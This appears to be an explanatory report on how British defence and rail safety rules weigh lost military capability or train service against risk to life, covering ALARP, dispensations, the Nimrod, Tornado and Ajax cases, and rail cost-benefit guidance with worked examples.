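Regulatory Article 1210 also treats urgency differently from leaflet 02/2011, which makes the operational imperative part of the ALARP judgement. Under the article, aviation duty holders must first reduce the risk until it is ALARP, then weigh the remaining risk against the expected benefit to decide whether it is tolerable. The article mentions urgent operational need only in the second step, where it may make tolerable a risk that would not be tolerable on a routine flight.

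This order makes it harder to use an urgent mission as an excuse for skipping a safety measure. The difference may be small in practice, because in the first step duty holders already count time as part of the sacrifice and consider both short-term and long-term measures.

On land, the ministry has used operational dispensations to let the forces use equipment outside its safe operating envelope, the limits within which the safety case shows it to be safe. The Defence Land Safety Regulator's *Land System Safety and Environmental Protection Defence Codes of Practice* (2017) described the procedure as follows.

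A command that expected to exceed those limits for a long period, such as an operational tour, had to request an initial dispensation, describing the operational imperative, the new use, its risks and the protective measures available on the spot. The dispensation could last no more than 28 days. During that time, a safety committee reviewed the safety case and compared the danger of continued use with the deaths or injuries that refusing the dispensation might cause.

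If the committee found adequate controls within the 28 days, it could recommend accepting the risk. The dispensation ended once the controls were in place and the team had revised the safety case. If the committee did not find adequate controls in time, it wrote a report and the risk went up the chain of command, to ministers if necessary, before the command could get a further dispensation.

The Defence Land Safety Regulator's *Defence Land Safety and Environmental Regulations* (2024) have since replaced this code, so the 28-day limit belongs to the earlier procedure. In April 2024, the month the new regulations came out, Defence Equipment and Support still referred to dispensations, along with "Operational Emergency Clearances" for aircraft and an "Operational Deficiency" system for ships.

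The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Safety Function Operating Model* (2026), which dates from 1 September, is newer and covers the whole ministry. It requires any risk that nobody can make both as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and tolerable to be referred to the Secretary of State. The leader of the relevant part of the ministry, such as the Chief of the Defence Staff for the armed forces, normally refers it, but one of that leader's direct subordinates can do so if there isn't time. Meanwhile the activity should stop unless there is an "overwhelming and previously ministerially endorsed operational imperative".

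This is stricter than the 2024 referral form, which let a senior duty holder decide that the imperative justified the risk and then inform ministers. The form gave the minister two options, neither of which included an order to stop. A minister could disagree with the duty holder's decision, but the only instruction that followed was to keep looking for ways to reduce the risk.

The new rule also leaves little room for the commanders' exception in leaflet 02/2011. A commander under fire has no time to ask a minister, so would have to rely on an operational imperative that ministers had endorsed before the operation. The Ministry of Defence does not explain how the two rules interact. Since the operating model is newer and applies across defence, it probably overrides the leaflet for anything longer than an emergency.

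### Two ways the rules can fail

The first weakness is that the people who want to use the equipment also define the need for it. Under the referral process, the armed forces judge both how important an operation is and whether it justifies the risk. For equipment in active operations, Defence Equipment and Support gives the final say during the process to the Chief of the Defence Staff or the authorised deployed commander. A commander who defines the need as "supporting operations" could use the equipment for almost anything.

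The requirement for a closely defined imperative with stated exclusions addresses this. If the army has excluded training, an instructor can't justify using the vehicle by saying that exercises are behind schedule. But the people who write the exclusions may make them too loose, so the ministry also needs a check from outside the operation.

One such check is that DE&S states the risk separately. The operator can accept a risk that DE&S is unable to declare ALARP, but cannot make DE&S declare it ALARP. The Defence Safety Authority provides another opinion. It is independent of the commands it regulates, although it reports to the same Secretary of State, and it has no vote on whether to accept a risk, even when its head has been told about it.

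Prior endorsement by a minister is a stronger check, because the minister is accountable to Parliament and can refuse. However, the minister endorses the imperative, not the particular risk. A minister might approve patrols in a region months before anyone discovers that the vehicles roll over, and the army could then cite that approval to continue. The Ministry of Defence still requires the army to refer the roll-over risk to the Secretary of State, who could stop the patrols, but they could continue in the meantime.

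The second weakness is that interim controls can become permanent. Once a speed limit is in place and accidents are rare, new axles may look less urgent than other spending. Each year of delay may seem tolerable, but crews remain exposed to a risk the ministry has already agreed to remove.

Cancelling the ALARP status when the programme slips is meant to prevent this. In principle the consequence is serious, because the leaflet's general prohibition then stops the vehicle from operating normally. But the Ministry of Defence does not say who must announce that the status has lapsed, or whether a team can set a new date and declare the risk ALARP again. A team under pressure to keep vehicles available has an obvious reason to do so.

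The 2026 operating model adds another check on delays caused by lack of money. A leader who can't make a risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) within existing budgets must escalate it, without waiting for attempts to find the money locally. The Ministry of Defence can then move funds from other work. This should expose stalled programmes sooner, provided that someone reports that they have stalled.

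Changes of personnel also help, because someone who didn't agree to the original timetable may be more willing to question it. The Ministry of Defence's Regulatory Article 1210 requires a new aviation duty holder to review every existing hazard and risk that credibly threatens life, and to be personally satisfied that each is ALARP and tolerable.

An expiry date would be a more reliable check, because the vehicle would have to stop running unless someone renewed the permission. Paragraph 22 of leaflet 02/2011 sets no maximum period for interim controls, so the vehicle is likely to keep running until someone points out that the programme is late. The 28-day limit on an initial dispensation forced a decision even if nobody had noticed a problem, although the Defence Land Safety Regulator set no maximum length for further dispensations. The same code required expiry dates on certificates exempting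 land equipment from legislation.

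## Defence cases in which capability was weighed against lives

Three cases show how far the Ministry of Defence weighed military capability against safety. A Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Two Tornado jets collided off the Scottish coast in 2012, killing three. Soldiers have reported injuries and illness after riding in Ajax, the army's new armoured vehicle. After the Tornado collision and before the Ajax case, the Supreme Court decided how closely judges may examine the ministry's choices about equipment.

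### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire on a routine mission over Helmand, shortly after refuelling in mid-air. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who investigated the loss for the government, explained in *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (2013) that leaking fuel had reached an exposed hot pipe. Enemy action played no part.

The RAF could have reduced the risk by no longer refuelling Nimrods in the air. It would have lost some capability, because an aircraft that can't refuel in flight has less time over the area it is watching. Engineers could also have redesigned the pipework, which would have kept each aircraft on the ground during the work. Nobody compared these losses with the risk to the crews, because the people who wrote the safety case had missed the hazard.

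BAE Systems and the ministry's Nimrod team produced that safety case, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. The ministry could not sensibly claim that those risks were ALARP, since nobody had established how large they were.

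A missed hazard distorts the test far more than a bias towards military capability does. Suppose the Nimrod fleet's true risk of losing an aircraft with 14 people on board was 1 in 100 each year. This probability is invented. At HSE's 2003 value of preventing a fatality (VPF), eliminating that risk would be worth about £187,000 a year. With a disproportion factor of 10, the ministry would have to accept a sacrifice of up to £1.87 million a year.

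If the safety case gave the chance as 1 in 100,000 instead, the limit would fall to about £1,900 a year, and almost any loss of flying time would exceed it. In this example, the mistake about the hazard changes the limit a thousandfold, while choosing a factor of 3 over a factor of 10 changes it a little more than threefold.

Haddon-Cave found that most of the pressure on the people responsible for airworthiness was financial. *The Nimrod Review* describes a shift in the ministry towards business targets at the expense of safety. The Defence Logistics Organisation, which supported the fleet, had to cut its output costs by 20% in five years. According to The Independent, a former senior RAF officer told Haddon-Cave that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead. Operations added to the pressure. A 1998 document had warned of a conflict between shrinking resources and growing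 demands, including operational ones.

That warning is the closest thing to a capability argument made before the accident. It described a fleet with too much to do and too little money, but did not weigh any particular safety measure against the missions the RAF would lose by adopting it.

After the accident, the Ministry of Defence gave up some capability by ending air-to-air refuelling, which it listed among the steps that had made the Nimrod safer. The fleet kept flying, which suggests that the loss was bearable and that the RAF could have accepted it earlier if it had known about the danger. This inference is uncertain because demand for Nimrods over Afghanistan may have been greater in 2006.

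At the inquest in May 2008, the coroner, Andrew Walker, said the fleet should not fly until it met the legal test of ALARP. Ministers refused to ground it. Their main public argument was that changes since the accident had made it safe to fly. They could have argued instead that troops in Afghanistan needed the aircraft so badly that it should fly before the risk was ALARP, a case that the ministry's later guidance on continued use provides for.

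### The Tornado collision

The two Tornados were on separate training flights from RAF Lossiemouth on 3 July 2012 when they collided 920 feet above the Moray Firth. Aerossurance's *Military Mid Air Collisions* notes that they were operating independently. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates military flying, investigated, and its *Service Inquiry* (2014) concluded that the crews had not recognised that their flight paths were converging.

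The RAF had long known about a possible safeguard against this, an electronic system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. Irwin Mitchell, the law firm representing one victim's family, says in *Loved Ones Of Squadron Leader Killed In Tragedy Reiterate Call* that the investigators warned of failures to act on earlier recommendations to install such systems. According to Angus Robertson, the Scottish National Party's defence spokesman, the ministry committed to a system for the Tornado in 1998, cancelled it 12 years later and then reversed the cancellation. He told The Herald that the inquiry had found the delays were "financially driven".

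Money is the best-supported explanation for the delay, though Robertson was an opposition politician and the base was in his constituency. A ministry spokesman quoted in The Press and Journal said that the missing system had not caused the accident, but was one of 17 contributory factors that made it more likely. That is relevant to how much safety the system would have added, but it doesn't explain why the system was late.

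Aircraft availability is a weaker explanation. Fitting the system would have taken each jet out of use for a while, but the ministry had 14 years between its commitment and the collision, so it could probably have done the work during planned maintenance. Operational priority is a weaker reason still for leaving the system out altogether, because a warning system barely reduces what a jet can do. The system might even increase capability if it let pilots train safely in busier airspace.

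The capability argument is more relevant to the interim controls. Nexa Law, a law firm, lists other contributory factors, including the lack of an electronic planning aid, ineffective flight authorisation, and decisions that led to a descent without a radar service. The RAF could have banned such descents until it had fitted the warning system. Crews would presumably have lost some low-level training, and squadron commanders could have counted the cancelled flights. No such count seems to have influenced the decisions about the warning system.

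The delay also shows how postponing a measure can weaken the case for it. The RAF retired the Tornado in 2019, so a system fitted in 1998 would have protected crews for about 21 years, but one fitted in 2010 for only nine. If the yearly risk stayed the same, the safety benefit would have fallen by more than half, but the cost of fitting the system would not necessarily have fallen. A ministry that put off the work for long enough might then be able to show that it was no longer reasonably practicable.

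A lack of money could not have excused the delay under the reasonable practicability test, but no Scottish fatal accident inquiry has examined the ministry's reasons. Scottish Legal News' *Crown Office rules no further Inquiry necessary over 2012 Tornado collision* reports that prosecutors decided the Service Inquiry was enough.

### Ajax before 2025

Ajax is a family of tracked vehicles, mainly for reconnaissance, that the army ordered from General Dynamics in 2014. It is the best of the three cases for studying lost capability because the safety restrictions themselves reduced what soldiers could do with the vehicles.

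The Ajax vehicles that General Dynamics delivered for trials produced noise and vibration above the statutory limit. Quin, then procurement minister, gave Parliament the medical results in December 2021 (*Defence Ministerial oral statement on the AJAX programme*). Seventeen people were still under specialist care for their hearing. Doctors had recommended long-term limits on noise exposure for 11 people, seven of whom had hearing problems before they worked on Ajax. The ministry had not established that Ajax caused the hearing loss, but thought it might have contributed in a small number of cases. Ripley (2021) puts the number of soldiers exposed to unsafe levels at 310.

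Quin (2021) told Parliament that people had raised concerns about vibration before the army's trials of Ajax began. In the *Ajax Noise and Vibration Review* (2021), the Ministry of Defence's safety director, David King, found that officials treated safety as less important than cost and time. He also found that the army did not believe the vehicle was harming people, because it tacitly expected soldiers to put up with noise and vibration.

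Expecting this is different from deciding that military capability was worth the injuries. Soldiers also could not knowingly accept the risk as part of their duty while the army did not believe there was one. Unless the army had an exemption, no amount of military capability could have justified exceeding the statutory limit.

The army imposed interim controls. Press reports in June 2021 said that trial crews could spend no more than 105 minutes in the vehicle and drive no faster than 20 miles an hour. Under those limits, a crew could travel at most 35 miles.

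An analyst could also roughly price the lost capability by working out what it would cost to replace. A six-hour reconnaissance task would need four crews in turn, assuming that a crew could not go back into the vehicle on the same day. With three soldiers in each crew, the army would need 12 people for a job designed for three, and some way of getting the relief crews to the vehicle. The cost of all this would be the minimum cost of the restriction, because it would leave out the cost of arriving late or being unable to outrun an enemy.

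Civil Service World's *MoD creates more routes for officials to raise safety concerns following review* reports that the ministry later promised to equip vehicles in future trials with instruments that measure noise and vibration as the crew drives, so that the crew could stop before reaching harmful levels. This is more precise than a fixed time limit, which has to be short enough for the worst vehicle on the roughest ground. With live measurements, a crew in a smoother vehicle can keep going, so the army can get the same protection while giving up less training.

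### The 2025 declaration and its withdrawal

Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness, declared on 5 November 2025 that Ajax had reached initial operating capability, the status an Ajax squadron needs before it can deploy on operations. The day before, he had asked the head of the programme, the army's most senior officers and the National Armaments Director about the safety risk. They assured him that the problems were in the past. An official review by the engineer Jonathan Simcock, described in *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax* (Felstead, 2026), found that this was false. Later that month the army stopped an exercise called Titan Storm after 33 soldiers reported symptoms of noise and vibration injuries.

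Pollard then withdrew permission in stages. Markson (2026) gives the dates of the pauses in *‘Angry is an understatement’*, and The Week's *Why ‘troubled’ Ajax tanks are making a comeback* describes the restart. LBC's *Troubled Ajax Army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds* covers the position at the end of November 2026.

| Date | Decision | Permitted use of Ajax | Source |
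|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2025 | Pollard declares initial operating capability | Operations, training and trials | Felstead |
| Later in November 2025 | Pollard pauses training after Titan Storm | Trials and testing only | Markson |
| December 2025 | Pollard halts trials and testing | None of these uses | Markson |
| January 2026 | Pollard withdraws initial operating capability and says that trials will resume | Trials and testing, once they restart | Markson |
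| Spring 2026 | Pollard announces a phased restart under strict controls, without the 23 vehicles used in Titan Storm | Controlled trials | The Week |
| By 30 November 2026 | The army has resumed some training | Limited training | LBC |

The army probably lost little immediate fighting power because of these pauses. Ajax had held its operating status for only a few weeks, and Simcock concluded that its quality in November 2025 was "well short" of what operations would have required. The vehicles were unreliable and hard to operate and maintain. The army lost training and time, so it would wait longer for a usable vehicle, but it did not lose a working reconnaissance force. Anyone who claims that a safety measure would sacrifice military capability first has to show that the equipment provides that capability.

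The army's investigators found no single cause for the symptoms at Titan Storm. They blamed technical faults, including incorrect track tension and loose or missing bolts on the engine deck, and thought cold might have contributed. In 2026 the ministry said that Ajax was safe if soldiers operated and maintained it correctly within its design limits, and expected them to carry out maintenance checks every time they stopped.

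In *Drift at the MoD* (June 2026), MPs on the Public Accounts Committee doubted that soldiers who might use the Ajax armoured vehicle for long periods in combat could realistically keep within set limits on its use. The report adds that vehicles which injure soldiers "outside rigid parameters" would be of little use on a modern battlefield (quoted in Dartford, *MPs question if Army's £6.3 billion Ajax armoured vehicle will ever be*).

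The ministry could have answered part of this criticism with numbers. If a check took 10 minutes and a crew stopped 12 times a day, the crew would lose two hours a day. The checks might also create a new danger in war, since soldiers would presumably have to climb out of an armoured vehicle to inspect its tracks. The interim control is a small burden on Salisbury Plain but could be a very large one under fire, so a single figure for that burden would be misleading.

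A permanent fix may replace some of the checks. The package that Pollard announced on 30 November 2026 includes an automatic track tensioner, which still has to pass its trials, according to Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026). The package raises the budget by £2.2 billion, but Pollard said that most of this was for maintenance and support the ministry had always planned to buy, so the full sum is not the cost of making Ajax safe.

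He also said that evidence, rather than "artificial timelines", would determine what the army did next with the vehicle. This is understandable after the premature declaration in 2025, but the ministry's guidance on continued use requires a programme with dates. The ministry can do both by setting a deadline for installing the tensioner and using the test results to decide when Ajax can return to operations.

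Deliveries have continued, and by September 2026 the ministry had accepted 227 of the 589 vehicles it ordered (Καραϊωσηφίδης, *Βρετανικό τεθωρακισμένο Ajax*, 2026). Pollard has kept the programme because he considers Ajax integral to how the army fights and to Britain's contribution to NATO.

Ajax also shows a limit of ministerial approval as a safety check. Pollard asked about safety before he signed, but he depended on answers from people who wanted the programme to succeed. Newsbomb's *Τι αποκαλύπτει νέα έκθεση-κόλαφος για τα βρετανικά τεθωρακισμένα οχήματα Ajax*, a Greek summary of Simcock's findings, says that the commander of land forces had advised that the vehicle was not ready. If so, the declaration went ahead despite the right objection. Simcock found no evidence that leaders knowingly hid safety concerns from ministers. He blamed optimism, poor communication and a failure to listen.

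An earlier reviewer, the barrister Clive Sheldon, had found similar problems in 2023. Cartlidge told Parliament in *Ministerial statement on Ajax Lessons Learned Review* that Sheldon had described staff as reluctant to raise problems and senior people as sometimes reluctant to hear them. Sheldon also criticised the conflicting priorities of the programme's head. Two years before Titan Storm, the ministry accepted 15 of his 24 recommendations in full and the other nine in principle.

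### What the courts will review

The Ministry of Defence can't avoid all scrutiny by calling a decision military. Smith v Ministry of Defence (2013) arose from the deaths of three soldiers and injuries to two others in Iraq between 2003 and 2006. Some of the claims concerned a Challenger tank hit by friendly fire. The claimants accused the ministry of failing to provide available technology that would have reduced this risk (Solomou, 2013, *Case Comment*). Other claims concerned deaths in lightly armoured Snatch Land Rovers.

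The ministry asked the courts to dismiss the claims before trial. It relied partly on combat immunity, the rule that the armed forces are not liable in negligence for what they do in active operations against an enemy. A majority of the Supreme Court allowed the negligence claims to proceed. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2013), the court held that judges should interpret combat immunity narrowly and not extend it to planning and preparation for active operations.

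Lord Hope mainly distinguished decisions made with time to think from decisions made under fire. Solicitors Journal's *Soldiers' Iraq damages claims can go ahead, Supreme Court rules* quotes him placing training and the fitting of equipment to tanks in the first group. For example, a commander who orders a driver to break a speed limit to escape an ambush would be protected, but an official who decided months earlier not to fit safer axles might have to defend that choice in court.

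The boundary is less clear for preparations close to the fighting. New Law Journal's *Armed forces* (2013) says the settled law covers some planning for operations in which troops might come under attack, and confirms that the forces have no duty to maintain a safe system of work in battle. An equipment decision made the night before an assault could fall on either side of the boundary.

The families also relied on the right to life under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court left more room for political judgement on this claim. Lord Hope thought that Article 2 would not normally apply to high-level procurement decisions closely tied to policy, or to the actions of people in direct contact with the enemy. In cases between those extremes, a court would have to look at the facts.

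On this reasoning, combat immunity would not bar claims over soldiers' exposure to excessive vibration in Ajax trials, or over the Nimrod safety case, which BAE Systems and the ministry prepared long before XV230's last flight. The decision to cancel the Tornado warning system would be harder to challenge under Article 2 if senior officials had made it as part of a wider spending decision.

The court decided only that the claims could go to trial, not that the ministry had been negligent. Critics still thought it had gone too far. *The judicialisation of war?* (Scorer, 2013) reports one observer's fear that the judgment had effectively destroyed combat immunity, and that soldiers might seek injunctions to halt operations. That seems exaggerated, since the court also kept the immunity for actual fighting.

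The court also did not apply the test of gross disproportion. A negligence claim depends on whether the ministry took reasonable care, without a strong presumption in favour of the safety measure. Smith therefore establishes that judges can examine some decisions about military equipment, but it contains no formula for weighing lost capability against lives.

### How the cases compare

| | Nimrod | Tornado | Ajax |
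|---|---|---|---|
| Capability that a precaution would cost | Time over the area the aircraft was watching | Aircraft time for fitting the system; some low-level training under interim controls | Speed, time in the vehicle, training |
| Main reason for not acting sooner | The safety case missed the hazard; budgets took priority | Money, on Robertson's account | Cost and schedule took priority; the army expected soldiers to endure the vibration |
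| Price put on the lost capability | None, because nobody had identified the hazard | None known | None known |

None of the three records contains good evidence that, before anyone was hurt, officials openly weighed the military capability they would lose against the risk to life and chose to accept the risk.

But the ministry did not generally use capability as an excuse afterwards either. It defended the Nimrod as safe, and described the missing Tornado system as a contributory factor rather than the cause. Ministers did cite the military need for Ajax, but to justify keeping the programme, not to explain why crews had been riding in vehicles that could harm them.

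Defence guidance therefore partly addresses the wrong problem. Its rules on recording reasons and defining the operational imperative would make an exaggerated capability claim easier to spot. But in these cases the process failed earlier, when people missed a hazard, ignored a warning or ran short of money, so there was no capability claim to examine. The requirement to search actively for hazards and further measures would have helped more, if people had followed it.

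Three cases are a small sample, and a biased one, because governments order inquiries when something has gone wrong. A team that correctly judged a restriction to be worth the lost capability would probably have prevented the accident, and nobody would have investigated its reasoning. We therefore can't tell from these cases how often the ministry gets the balance right, but they do suggest that when it gets the balance wrong, it usually hasn't deliberately chosen military capability over safety.

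## How British rail guidance counts lost train service

Rail guidance has to specify whose losses count before anyone can weigh them against safety, because a measure that slows trains affects several parties. If it adds five minutes to every journey on a line, the train operator may sell fewer tickets, Network Rail may owe the operator money, and each passenger arrives five minutes later. By contrast, when the army slows a vehicle down, the Ministry of Defence both makes the decision and loses the military capability.

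ORR's *Internal guidance on cost benefit analysis in support of safety-related investment decisions* (2016) is the most explicit British guidance on counting lost train service. It set out for the regulator's inspectors what a company's CBA should contain. ORR has since withdrawn it, but its successors are based on the same legal test.

### Whose losses count

Under the 2016 guidance, the cost of a safety measure is its net cost to the duty holder. This covers installation, operation, training, extra maintenance and interest on borrowed money, plus an allowance for projects' tendency to cost more than planned. It also covers continuing revenue losses, "for example if trains are slowed down". Like HSE's checklist, the guidance excludes passengers' inconvenience. It also excludes the cost to them of travelling some other way. Either can count only if the duty holder pays for it, for instance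 through compensation.

The safety benefit has no such limit and includes every reduction in risk to passengers, workers and the public. When a company assesses a speed limit, it therefore counts the full reduction in risk to passengers' lives, but counts their lost time only if the delay costs the company money.

### How contracts turn delay into a cost

Network Rail earns no fares from the trains that use its tracks. Slower trains would cost it little if its contracts with train operators didn't make it pay for some of the disruption. Two schedules of the operators' track access agreements do this on the main line:

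- **Schedule 4** covers planned closures. When Network Rail takes over a line for engineering work, it compensates operators for lost revenue and some of their costs.
- **Schedule 8** covers lateness and cancellations. An operator receives compensation for the revenue it loses when Network Rail or another operator causes the disruption.

Suppose Network Rail closes a line for a weekend to install a safety device. The operators lose £400,000 in fares and spend £100,000 on replacement buses, and Network Rail pays them £450,000 in Schedule 4 compensation. Passengers lose time worth £900,000. Network Rail's CBA should include the £450,000 but leave out the operators' remaining £50,000 loss and the passengers' £900,000, because Network Rail does not bear those losses.

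ORR's *Internal guidance on cost benefit analysis in support of safety-related investment decisions* (2008) records that, when the regulator consulted on an earlier version, Network Rail suggested that a duty holder should sometimes consider the costs to other duty holders with whom it has contracts. ORR disagreed, saying that a duty holder could count the compensation it paid but not costs that fell on others.

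Compensation moves a loss from one company to another without increasing it. An operator that loses £400,000 in fares and receives £400,000 from Network Rail has no net loss. A joint analysis by the two companies that included both the lost fares and the compensation would count the same money twice.

A train that keeps to a slower timetable isn't late, so once an operator has published longer journey times, Network Rail would presumably owe nothing under Schedule 8 for the extra minutes. If the operator were deciding on the speed limit, it could still count its lost fares, but Network Rail could count them only if another part of the contract made it pay.

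These differences may matter less in future. In their open letter *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail*, ORR directors Godfrey and Hines (2026) look forward to the integration of track and trains under the planned Great British Railways. If one organisation ran both, payments between its departments would cancel out, and it would bear the cost of any lost fares itself.

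### Savings and rescheduling

Some safety measures improve the service. A device that prevents derailments may also prevent smaller faults that make trains late, which would reduce Network Rail's Schedule 8 payments. Where such savings were significant, ORR subtracted them from the cost of the measure, along with any repair bills the measure would avoid, rather than adding them to the safety benefit.

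In 2008 Network Rail wanted to decide for itself whether to subtract these savings, and ORR again refused. The dispute matters because a saving can make a measure compulsory. Suppose a device costs £10 million, has a safety benefit of £3 million and saves £2 million in compensation. Without the saving, the ratio of cost to benefit is 3.3. With it, the ratio is 2.7. If the disproportion factor is 3, Network Rail could refuse the device in the first case but would have to install it in the second. (ORR dropped fixed factors from its CBA guidance in 2008 and relies on judgement, so the factor of 3 is only an illustration.)

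Network Rail's own tool for level crossings treated savings differently. Arup found that it added them to the safety benefit, whereas the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), the industry's safety and standards body, subtracts them from the cost:

RSSB: (cost − savings) / safety benefit

Network Rail's level crossing tool: cost / (safety benefit + savings)

If one formula gives a ratio above 1, so does the other, but the two ratios can differ. For the £10 million device, RSSB's formula gives 2.7 and Network Rail's gives 2.0. If the saving were only £500,000, the ratios would be 3.2 and 2.9, so with a factor of 3 the choice of formula would decide whether Network Rail had to install the device. Arup reported that Network Rail had developed a new tool closer to RSSB's method.

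ORR also applied HSE's condition on temporary shutdowns to lost revenue. A company that relied on lost revenue to reject a measure had to show that it would still reject the measure if it were carried out during a planned closure.

Suppose another device costs £2 million to buy and fit, and has a safety benefit of £1.5 million. Closing the line just to fit it would lose £4 million in revenue, making the ratio of total cost to safety benefit 4. If engineers fit the device while the line is already closed for track renewal, the company avoids that loss and the ratio falls to 1.3. The company can't use the cost of the most disruptive schedule to justify rejecting the device.

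Rescheduling removes only temporary losses. A permanent speed limit reduces revenue for as long as it is in force, no matter when the company introduces it. Waiting for a planned closure also leaves people exposed to the risk, so the company may need an interim control, as the army does while it waits for new axles.

### What replaced the 2016 guidance

According to ORR's *Risk management* page, the regulator has updated its general guidance for inspectors and withdrawn its separate guidance on CBA. RSSB's *From risk to return* explains that ORR was withdrawing its version so that RSSB's could become the definitive source for the British railway. Godfrey and Hines confirm that RSSB then updated its guidance and its CBA tool in July 2025.

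RSSB had promised that the new text would give more detail on when to use CBA, what to include and how to interpret the result. Registered users can get the guidance through RSSB's *Safety-related cost-benefit analysis* page. In their public announcements, neither ORR nor RSSB mentioned any change to the treatment of passengers' delay.

Lost revenue probably still counts as a cost. The November 2022 edition of the general guidance for inspectors listed "any consequent productivity losses" as a cost, and ORR referred inspectors to the 2016 document for details. RSSB's older tool already combined RSSB's guidance with ORR's, according to RSSB's *Make smarter choices with our Cost-Benefit Analysis Tool*. RSSB worked with ORR on the 2025 update to avoid gaps.

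Passengers' uncompensated time probably still doesn't count, since the legal test is the same and including it would have been a major change. This is an inference, and a company relying on either rule should cite the 2025 text rather than a withdrawn document.

The 2022 edition contains another rule that affects service loss. ORR wanted companies to judge each precaution for the particular activity or piece of equipment, not by its total cost across the business. An operator could not reject a £10,000 guard for one machine on the grounds that it owned 500 similar machines.

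This works well for guards but less well for speed limits, because several limits together may reduce revenue by more than the sum of their separate effects. One limit that adds a minute might lose almost no passengers, but twenty of them on the same route would add 20 minutes, and many passengers might switch to driving or flying. An operator would need to assess the whole route to see this, without using the total loss as an excuse to reject every limit.

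There is little evidence yet of how the new approach treats slower trains. Network Rail must now use its CBA tool when it responds to recommendations from the Rail Accident Investigation Branch. Godfrey and Hines list three uses in their letter. Network Rail rejected changes to existing train protection equipment after a collision near Salisbury, partly because the changes would not have dealt with poor adhesion between wheels and rails. It accepted two sets of recommendations on managing trees and other vegetation because the safety benefits outweighed the costs. They don't mention lost service as a reason for any of these decisions.

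### Legal duty and business choice

RSSB's CBA guidance supports a broader framework, Taking Safe Decisions, which the industry first published in 2008. According to Jack's *Railway industry guidance on managing risks*, the framework separates three kinds of decision.

A company must take every measure that a specific rule or the reasonable practicability test requires. It may then go further for commercial reasons, such as protecting its reputation. The government can also require measures that the reasonable practicability test does not.

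The government required a form of train protection on main-line trains through the Railway Safety Regulations 1999, although a cost-benefit analysis had not supported the view that it was necessary to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Ministers can respond to public anxiety about accidents in a way that a company applying the legal test should not.

Many safety improvements are side effects of business decisions. In the 2008 consultation, RSSB gave the example of the European Railway Traffic Management System, a signalling system that was expected to improve safety but was mainly intended to improve performance and increase capacity. ORR agreed that companies did not have to start mainly commercial schemes for the sake of small safety benefits. By 2016 it had added that if a company does go ahead with such a scheme, it must include any reasonably practicable safety improvements.

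When a safety measure would slow trains, the framework lets a company count lost fares in the legal test as a cost of the measure. A general worry that slower trains will damage the brand or upset the company's long-term plans is a business consideration, and does not excuse the company from a measure that the law requires.

The distinction also affects how easily a company can restore the service later. It may lift a speed limit imposed purely for reassurance if its other measures still meet the legal duty. If the duty required the limit, ORR would usually accept its removal only where circumstances or knowledge of the hazard had changed, or where the cost of keeping it was clearly grossly disproportionate. A company that doesn't record why it imposed a limit may struggle to show years later which kind it was.

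Although the legal and commercial decisions are separate, commercial effects still count in the legal one. In the earlier example, the £2 million saving in compensation was a commercial benefit, but it lowered the cost enough to make the device legally necessary.

### Australian practice

Australian rail law has a similar test. *Meaning of duty to ensure safety so far as is reasonably practicable* (2021), from the national rail safety regulator, ONRSR, counts "any impact on productivity" in the cost of a measure and subtracts savings, including improved productivity. It does not state the British rule that only the duty holder's own costs count.

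The industry's voluntary guideline, RISSB's *Safe Decisions* (2016), is adapted from Taking Safe Decisions. It lists the costs to weigh against safety as "time, money, effort and inconvenience". The time and inconvenience could include passengers', but could equally be only the operator's own, like the "trouble" in Edwards. Since the guideline isn't enforceable, it would be weak support for adding something as major as passengers' time and inconvenience to the costs.

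RISSB is more helpful on avoidable losses. It says a company can't reject a safety measure because adding it late costs more, if the company could reasonably have identified the measure early in the project. By the same reasoning, a company that opened a line without an obvious safety device should not be able to reject the device because closing the line to fit it would lose revenue. ONRSR also expects companies to consider temporarily restricting operations while they develop a permanent control, so slower trains can be an interim control as well as a permanent one.

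### How the boundary changes the result

ORR's 2016 guidance includes a worked example of a scheme that costs £5 million, lasts ten years and prevents the equivalent of 0.6 deaths a year, with injuries counted as fractions of a death.

ORR first multiplies the cost by 1.19 to allow for indirect taxes such as VAT, because the value of preventing a fatality (VPF) already reflects prices that include them. This gives £5.95 million. The company repays that sum in ten equal parts and pays 6% interest on the outstanding balance. Discounted at 3.5% a year, the payments come to £6.67 million.

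At a VPF of £1.636 million, preventing 0.6 deaths a year is worth £0.98 million annually, or £9.04 million over ten years when discounted at the lower rate of 1.5% used for safety. The ratio of cost to benefit is 0.74, so ORR would expect the company to go ahead.

ORR's scheme has no effect on train times. Suppose instead that it slows the trains, and that each year the operator loses £1 million in revenue and passengers lose time worth £3 million. Discounted at 3.5%, ten years of lost revenue come to £8.32 million, and ten years of lost passenger time come to £24.95 million.

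| Costs included | Total cost | Cost divided by safety benefit |
|---|---|---|
| The scheme itself | £6.67 million | 0.74 |
| The scheme and lost revenue | £14.99 million | 1.66 |
| The scheme, lost revenue and passengers' time | £39.94 million | 4.42 |

With lost revenue included, the cost is 1.66 times the benefit, and the company has to use judgement. That ratio is unlikely to be grossly disproportionate, so the company would probably still have to adopt the scheme. If passengers' time counted too, the company might be able to refuse, because the ratio would be well above 3, though still below the factor of 10 that HSE has suggested for high risks to the public.

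Short delays would be enough to produce this result, even though the scheme would have prevented the equivalent of six deaths over ten years. If an hour of a passenger's time is worth £10, then £3 million a year equals a delay of one minute a day for about 50,000 people. With a factor of 3, the company could refuse the scheme once the lost passenger time was worth more than £1.46 million a year, or one minute a day for about 24,000 people.

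The ratio also depends on the estimate of lives saved. If the scheme prevented half as many deaths, the ratio with lost revenue alone would double to 3.3. This is why ORR wanted companies to vary their assumptions before drawing a conclusion.

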